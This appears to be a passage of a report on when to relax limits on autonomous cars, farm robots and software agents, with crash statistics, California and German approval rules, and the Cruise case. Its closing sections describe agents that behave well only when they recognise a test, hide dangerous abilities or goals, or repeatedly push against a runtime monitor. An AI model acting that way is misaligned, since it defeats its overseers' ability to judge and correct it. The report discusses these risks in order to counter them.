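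Tesla has aimed for software that can drive almost anywhere. It sells cars to private owners, who would have little use for a system that worked in only one city. Its driver-assistance software works on many kinds of road, but the owner must keep watching and be ready to take over. This approach rules out few trips, but a 40-minute commute takes 40 minutes of a person's attention. Each person can oversee only one car at a time, which research on robot teams calls a fan-out of one.

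The two companies' safety records are hard to compare. Waymo's record in 2026 includes the two fleet-wide recalls described earlier, but Waymo also publishes mileage figures that let outsiders calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other operators of highly automated cars publish no mileage figures or very limited ones. Their study did not cover cars that rely on a supervising owner.

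### The 2026 crash study

If driverless cars crash less often than people do, keeping them off a street allows some avoidable crashes to happen. Teoh and colleagues provide figures for a rough estimate. They began with 977 incidents involving highly automated cars, which several companies had reported as US regulators require. Many were trivial, such as a parking-gate arm touching a car. The researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They counted doubtful cases as reportable.

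This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024, in about 50 million miles. The rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
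| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so it means little. The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result. If human drivers had driven Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes in total. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

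A bigger problem for the comparison is that the human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo's cars used only parts of them. In San Francisco, the cars stayed roughly within the county, but the urban area includes Oakland. The researchers excluded freeways from both sets of figures, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes still happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph, compared with about a fifth of human drivers' crashes.

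These are shares of crashes, and the researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit to convert them into rates. It is unclear which side the difference favours, because slow streets should produce fewer serious crashes per mile but have more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians. Location alone could explain the whole gap only if human drivers crashed about a third as often on Waymo's streets as in the wider area, which seems unlikely. In San Francisco, a human crash rate on Waymo's streets 35% below the area's average would be enough, so the result there is much less certain.

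The finding on injuries needs more caution. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths per mile, but 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles, so the lack of fatal crashes is weak evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

Empty miles also matter because they transport no passengers. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, the rate per million miles with a passenger would be 2.56, which is 37% below the human rate instead of 68%. The true share is unpublished, and human taxi drivers also drive without passengers. But to know whether driverless taxis will reduce crashes, a city has to count the extra traffic they create.

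Taken at face value, the rates imply about 2.8 additional crashes for every million miles that a limit leaves to human drivers. This estimate applies only to streets like those where Waymo already drove. It doesn't support letting the cars onto freeways or into snow, since the study has no freeway data and Waymo's cars later entered closed freeway lanes. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the places a limit excludes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. IIHS president David Harkey likewise called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

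A narrow restriction can avoid some of this loss of usefulness. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes new rules that let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) impose targeted restrictions on an autonomous vehicle company when public safety requires them. If the company's vehicles have trouble with closed freeway lanes, for example, the DMV could ban them from freeways and let trips on city streets continue, rather than suspend the whole service.

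### California's rule on farm machines

California's rules for driverless cars let a company progress from testing with a safety driver to running a commercial service without one, but its rules for farm machines have no such path. Section 3441(b), a workplace-safety regulation from the 1970s, requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator at the controls. Manufacturers complained in ISHN's *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation* (2018) that this requirement would negate many of the benefits of automation.

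The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Board Staff Review* (2019) sets out an exception that lets the operator work outside the driver's seat, within 10 feet of the controls, if the machine travels at no more than 2 mph. At that speed, a machine that treats a strip 10 feet wide covers about 2.4 acres an hour, so a 200-acre vineyard would take both the machine and an operator about 83 hours. At $30 an hour for the operator, supervision costs $30 per machine-hour, compared with $3 if one person could supervise ten machines from the edge of the field. The European rules described earlier allow a remote supervisor, so the high cost comes from requiring a person beside every machine, which human oversight does not always need.

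Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that a 2024 memo from California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, allows driverless tractors if no workers are in the danger zone. How much this rule reduces a machine's usefulness depends heavily on the job. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes six robots that treat 200 acres of organic vineyard near Hopland with ultraviolet light to control mildew. They work after dark, when the rows can be empty, although a person in the field still controls the equipment. Clearing workers from the field at night disrupts little work, but the same requirement would rule out a machine that carries crates for pickers, because that machine is useful only with people around it.

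Growers argue that California's rule requiring a driver on autonomous tractors keeps workers in danger, because a driver can be crushed in a rollover or exposed to pesticide. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports that a Cal/OSHA engineer counted 14 tractor deaths from 2017 to 2022, nine of them from crushing. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers told regulators that putting a driver on an autonomous tractor adds a second source of human error. The California Farm Bureau also objects that similar machines already work without riders in parks and along roadsides, where the rule does not apply.

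The 14 deaths do not show how many lives driverless tractors would save. Removing the driver prevents driver deaths in rollovers, but it does not protect a worker standing in the tractor's path. It may put that worker in more danger if the tractor's sensors miss someone a driver would have seen.

Workers' representatives want evidence on that risk before the state changes the rule. Rob Carrion, of an equipment operators' union, asked for more information on accidents and near misses. When the Cal/OSHA Standards Board refused a petition from the tractor maker Monarch in 2022, several members objected that a trial of Monarch's tractors had not involved farmworkers' unions or labour advocates, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. Monarch had argued that the rule was ambiguous, but Cal/OSHA replied that the rule clearly covers autonomous equipment,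 according to the board's *Proposed Petition Decision*.

The board told its staff in 2022 to follow Monarch's trial, but in November 2025 the company laid off 97 workers. Miiller describes an impasse in which unions want data from Californian farms, but farms cannot collect it without breaking the rule. This is partly right, since companies can apply for an experimental exemption but only Monarch had completed the process by late 2025. Farms could also test in empty fields, for example by putting dummies in a tractor's path, but this would not show how tractors and pickers behave around one another over a whole day.

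Regulatory staff found almost no data on injuries from autonomous tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors. These tractors could work for years in other states without producing the evidence California wants, unless somebody records their accidents, near misses and hours of work.

Agri-Pulse lists four options from the staff's report. The state could allow only light, slow machines near people, require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing, approve each machine before commercial use, or make no new rule and rely on exemptions. Light machines do less work, observers must be paid, and individual approval causes delay. An investor warned the board that startups that raise 18 months of funding at a time could fail while waiting a year for a permit.

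The Mendocino Voice reported that, as of 31 August 2026, the board had not formally proposed a change or included the subject on any of its agendas that year. The operator requirement therefore remained in force.

### When oversight defeats the purpose

The farm rule illustrates a broader objection. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that effective oversight can be so expensive that it undermines an agent's main selling point, its ability to work by itself. The article makes this claim in one sentence, without measuring the cost, but a simple calculation shows when it holds.

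Overseeing an agent defeats the purpose of using it once checking and correcting its work takes as long as doing the work without it. Suppose a clerk needs 10 minutes to prepare a document. If an agent prepares it, she spends 6 minutes checking the result and redoes one document in five from scratch, which takes her an average of 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 minutes per document. The agent saves her 2 minutes. If checking took 8 minutes, the agent would save her no time.

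This applies to agents that people buy to save labour. The vineyard robots also replace sulphur sprays and weigh about a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig. A grower might want them for those reasons even if each needed a full-time supervisor.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, offer designers of office agents a way to adjust the balance. Their "agency" is close to what IMDA calls the action space, but also includes the information an agent can reach. They rank agency and autonomy on five levels each. Agency runs from working only with text that a person supplies to making final changes in official records, and autonomy from carrying out single commands to working alone while a person monitors. They sketch curves joining combinations of equal "operational viability", meaning that a designer has no reason to prefer one to another under the rules that apply.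 Along a curve, an agent can have a wider action space if it has less autonomy.

An agent that can change official records may be viable if an official triggers every step. An agent that scans new laws and writes summaries may be viable without approval at each step, because it cannot change any records. A designer can also make the actions themselves less risky, for example by having the agent write only drafts, so that a person can discard a bad one before it takes effect.

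The limits on driverless vehicles loosely fit this pattern. Waymo's cars drive with much autonomy in a small area, while Tesla's driver-assistance software works on many roads under a driver's supervision. California's option of allowing light, slow machines near people would also reduce supervision in exchange for a smaller action space.

Safin and Balta acknowledge that their curves are qualitative and need testing. Two designs on the same curve can also take very different amounts of human time. Suppose a field has 1,000 weeds. One robot can remove them all but needs a 4-second approval for each, which takes a person 67 minutes. Another needs no approval but isn't allowed to touch weeds close to the crop, so a worker removes those by hand at 15 seconds each. The two robots take the same amount of human time if the second leaves about 267 weeds. If it leaves 100, the worker needs only 25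 minutes.

The trade also depends on people catching errors when they approve actions, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command they were shown. If the person supervising the first robot approves weeds as carelessly, the company pays for 67 minutes of her time and still gets a robot with a wide action space and very little oversight.

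## Deciding when to widen a limit

A company that knows what it loses by keeping a limit has a reason to relax it, but the agent's record covers only work done within that limit. *Staged deployment* is a way to gradually collect evidence of how the agent performs beyond it. People let the agent work within a limit, study the results, widen the limit a little, and restore the previous limit if the results get worse.

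### Widening one step at a time

Suppose the weed company wants its robots to work in carrots as well as beet and onions, and in winds of up to 20 km/h instead of 15. It should make one change at a time. If it makes both at once and errors triple, it can't tell whether the new crop or the stronger wind caused the increase. It also has to test the robots in carrots in the stronger wind, because carrot leaves may be easy to recognise in calm air but hard to recognise when the wind moves them.

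The company should decide beforehand which results would make it return the robots to the old limit. If one spray in 1,000 has hit a crop plant so far, it might stop work in carrots after four such errors in the first 1,000 sprays there. If the error rate in carrots is the same as in beet, the chance of reaching four errors is only about 2%. If the rate is five times as high, the chance is about 73%. A threshold of three errors would raise the chance of detecting that fivefold increase to about 88%, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 8%.

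Herbicide takes days to show its effect, so the company has to wait before it counts the errors and takes the next step. It also has to keep the old arrangement available, because a farm that has dismissed the workers who sprayed by hand can't easily return to a rule that leaves the carrots to them.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. After 10,000 sprays without an error, the company can claim an error rate below 0.03%. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need nearly 16,000 sprays to make the same claim.

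The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If reviewers notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.06%. It also assumes that sprays fail independently of each other, which is doubtful when many share the same light and soil. If the robot made its 10,000 sprays over 20 days, the company has seen only 20 days' weather. Weather that ruins a whole day's work could still occur on up to 14% of days.

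The bound applies only to tasks like those in the record. The 10,000 clean sprays in beet and onions are no evidence of how well the robot recognises carrots. If a tenth of the sprays after widening are in carrots, and a fifth of those hit a crop plant, the overall error rate would be about 2%, more than 60 times the bound.

Another 10,000 clean sprays under the wider limit would not be enough either, because only 1,000 of them would be in carrots, which supports a bound of 0.3% there. Reaching 0.03% for carrots would take 100,000 sprays at that ratio, so a separate test entirely in carrots is quicker. Some of the old record still helps. The robot's brakes work the same way in a carrot field on similar soil, so the company doesn't have to test them again from the beginning.

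### Testing the supervisors too

A wider limit can overload the supervisor even if the robots make no more errors per spray. Five robots that each need 2 minutes of help after every 20 minutes alone take up 45% of one person's time. If they each need 3 minutes after every 10 when working in carrots, they take up 115%.

The company should therefore test its supervisors before it widens the limit. It could have all the robots call for help at once and time how long the last one waits. It could also plant photographs of wrongly sprayed carrots among the real photographs that reviewers check. The 3/*n* bound shows how large this second test has to be. A reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors may still miss almost 10% of errors in the long run.

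Such a test might have shown Waymo before the San Francisco blackout that its confirmation checks could overload its assistants. Watching a single car drive would not have revealed this.

### Who decides in Germany and California

A company can widen the limits on its own farm robots as it likes, as long as it follows machinery law. Germany and California require official approval for driverless cars, but they divide the decision differently.

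Germany's rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance last amended in May 2026. California's are in its DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which the state approved on 28 April 2026.

| | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, and usually a state authority approves each operating area | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the vehicle and its operating conditions together |
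| Who applies | The manufacturer for the vehicle, its keeper for the area | The manufacturer |
| Main evidence for a wider area | A digital map, the purpose and conditions of operation, and proof that a supervisor can act at any time | An updated safety case and 25,000 test miles for most cars |
| Standard | No significant danger to people beyond the usual risk of local traffic | No "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury |

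In Germany the keeper, usually the company that runs the service, draws the operating area. Under section 9 of the ordinance, the authority must find that the approved vehicle can handle the driving there by itself and that the roads meet its technical requirements. The authority can ask an outside expert to assess the area. The authority does not consider unforeseeable circumstances, so it might approve an area without asking how the cars would behave in a city-wide power cut.

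Each area also needs a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the driving function off from a distance and approve manoeuvres. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic law, the road-traffic act requires it to bring itself to a safe state and suggest possible manoeuvres to the supervisor (quoted in Fischer, 2025, a presentation on vehicle approval). The supervisor can also make a car stop at the safest possible place, according to a 2021 text from the federal parliament (Deutscher Bundestag). An application for an area must include a declaration that the necessary staff and equipment are in place, so the authority considers supervision each time a company wants to expand.

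California starts from a list of changes. Under section 228.12, a manufacturer must apply again before it lets its cars:

- drive at a different level of automation;
- use a new type of road;
- exceed the approved top speed by more than 15 mph;
- enter a new geographic area;
- drive in conditions that the permit excluded;
- operate on different days or at different hours.

Adding a new make or model also requires an application. The manufacturer must certify that the cars are designed so that they can't drive themselves outside the approved domain. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case.

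The number of cars is not on the list, so a company can apparently grow from 100 cars to 1,000 on the same streets without a new application, although its remote assistants will have ten times as many cars to help. It must notify the DMV of changes to its remote assistants but does not need approval. The 30-second rule for emergency calls does put some pressure on the company to have enough staff.

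The 25,000 test miles are weak evidence about crashes. The crash study found that human drivers have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, which is about a tenth of a crash in 25,000 miles. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have a 36% chance of finishing the test without a crash. A car would need to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than people do. The company may also test with a safety driver, who can prevent crashes the system would have caused.

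The test miles must be spread "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the rule sets no minimum for the new part. If a new district makes up a tenth of the domain and the company spreads its testing evenly, only 2,500 miles would be driven there. Those miles can still expose frequent problems, such as cars getting stuck at a particular junction, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rare dangers.

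California's rules are more precise about tightening limits again. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists fleet size, location, speed and weather among the restrictions the department can now impose. The department can act immediately when it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has corrected the fault, but Section 228.22 sets no new test mileage. That is a weakness, because Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes only months after an earlier fix for construction zones.

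The ordinance also lets the German motor authority suspend a vehicle's permit while it investigates, and requires it to revoke the permit if it cannot rule out danger to people. But Germany has had little expansion to reverse. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the parliament's research service, found in May that no significant number of driverless (Level 4) vehicles had entered service. *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) attributes the long trial phase to a system that deliberately puts testing before rapid growth. The research service's sources mainly blame the lack of common international rules, which makes it hard to sell the cars in enough countries. Waymo plans to open a commercial service in Munich towards the end of 2027, which would test the German procedure on a company used to expanding quickly.

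### Federal standards in preparation

California and Germany both ask whether a car is safe enough, but neither prescribes a common test of how well it drives. The US federal regulator, NHTSA, began developing performance tests and standards for how driverless cars should behave in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*.

The rules were still at an early stage in July. The federal agenda of 7 July lists an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on "performance assessments", according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). In such a notice, an agency asks for comments before proposing a rule. On 30 July NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards, which will arrive in 2029 if the work takes the full three years. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous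 Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety objected that the consortium must not replace binding federal rules.

Other federal work is meant to remove obstacles. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes eight planned rules that would adapt ten existing vehicle standards to automated driving. In June NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for driverless vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

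A federal test could give the states better evidence than 25,000 miles of driving. It could also reduce their control, because the federal government wants a single national standard to replace differing state rules. The Eno Center notes that Congress would have to act before federal standards could override state law.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The 2023 expansion of robotaxis in San Francisco shows how widening several limits at once can go wrong. Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, could charge for driverless rides only in part of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It asked to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, and Waymo made a similar request.

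The decision was up to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. Cruise already had a deployment permit from the DMV, and it gave the commission a plan for keeping passengers safe. It had also published its own analysis of its first million driverless miles, which found 54% fewer collisions than human drivers had in comparable conditions.

San Francisco's fire department objected that it had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. The city's transport agencies wanted the companies to expand in steps. On 10 August 2023 the commission approved both requests, three to one. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to judge the cars against human drivers.

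A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

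A million miles was too little to reveal such a rare accident. A fleet of 300 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in about 33 days, so it can expect a once-in-a-million-miles event about every month. Halving the fleet made such events half as frequent but did not change what a car would do with a person underneath it. The car's fallback was to pull over, which in this case caused further injury.

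The same vote gave Waymo the same freedom, and its service in the city grew to millions of miles a year. The commission therefore could not tell from its evidence which company would lose its permits within three months and which would keep expanding. The fire department's complaints were closer to the problem because they concerned how the cars behaved in unusual situations, but they applied to both companies. Expanding in steps, as the city had asked, would not have prevented every accident, but it would have put fewer people at risk while evidence accumulated.

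### Relaxing approvals for software agents

Widening a limit on a software agent usually means letting it do more without asking. The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends "graduated autonomy". People can relax the requirement to approve an agent's actions if it proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

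Developers are supposed to base the decision to widen a limit on data about the agent's performance. The organisations that use the agent should also consider how risky, reversible and complex each action is. An agent that has drafted 10,000 good emails might therefore be allowed to send routine ones without approval but still have to ask before it deletes an account. This avoids the statistical mistake of treating success at one kind of task as evidence about another.

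The guidance does not specify how much reliable work is enough to widen a limit. The companion report acknowledges that rules and governance lag behind the practice of giving agents more autonomy as they perform well. The report also leaves out agents that work as their developers built them to but pursue the wrong goals effectively, and a good record would be least trustworthy for these agents.

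### Why a good record can mislead

Reviewers become less attentive when an agent does well, and this can cancel out the agent's improvement. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a week and reviewers catch 90, so 10 get through. A better version makes 20, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch 8, so 12 get through. The company's log shows that caught errors fell from 90 a week to 8, which seems to justify relaxing the checks further. The company could detect the problem by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

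Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify this fatigue as a central weakness of approval requests. Asking for fewer approvals may help, but it also widens the limit, so a company should check that reviewers catch more errors in the requests that remain.

The company also has a financial reason to widen limits, because it gains from every new street or task while other people bear much of the harm. In July 2026 the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, called for Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps" on driverless vehicles, according to Holland & Knight (2026), though he also wanted mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. The German technology association Bitkom wants to drop the compulsory test drive from regular vehicle checks. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that modern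 systems diagnose their own faults. Neither proposal is unreasonable in itself, and limits that keep out a safer machine also cause harm. But a self-diagnosis can miss a fault that a test drive would reveal, particularly if the fault is in the diagnostic software.

Pressure can also distort the evidence. A robot that fails once in 333 tasks on average has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. If the company repeats the 1,000-task test until the robot passes, it has a 64% chance of getting a pass within 20 attempts. A regulator therefore needs to see every attempt and should set the criteria before testing starts.

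An agent may also behave differently once people relax its restrictions. The simplest reason is that it can now do things the restrictions prevented. A robot that has never left its field may have stayed there only because the runtime monitor kept stopping it. Before the company moves the boundary, it should check how often the monitor intervened. A robot that tried to cross the boundary 40 times has a worse record than one that never tried, even though neither left the field.

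The problem Osogami raised, that an agent may recognise a test and behave well during it, is harder to solve. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent may hide dangerous abilities or conceal that its goals differ from its developers'. If an agent behaves well because people check every action, its record does not show how it will behave without those checks. The company can make the two situations more alike by continuing to review a random sample of actions after it stops requiring approval, without letting the agent know which ones. If one action in 100 is harmful, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action. But the review happens after the action, so this works only where people can still undo the harm or tolerate it.
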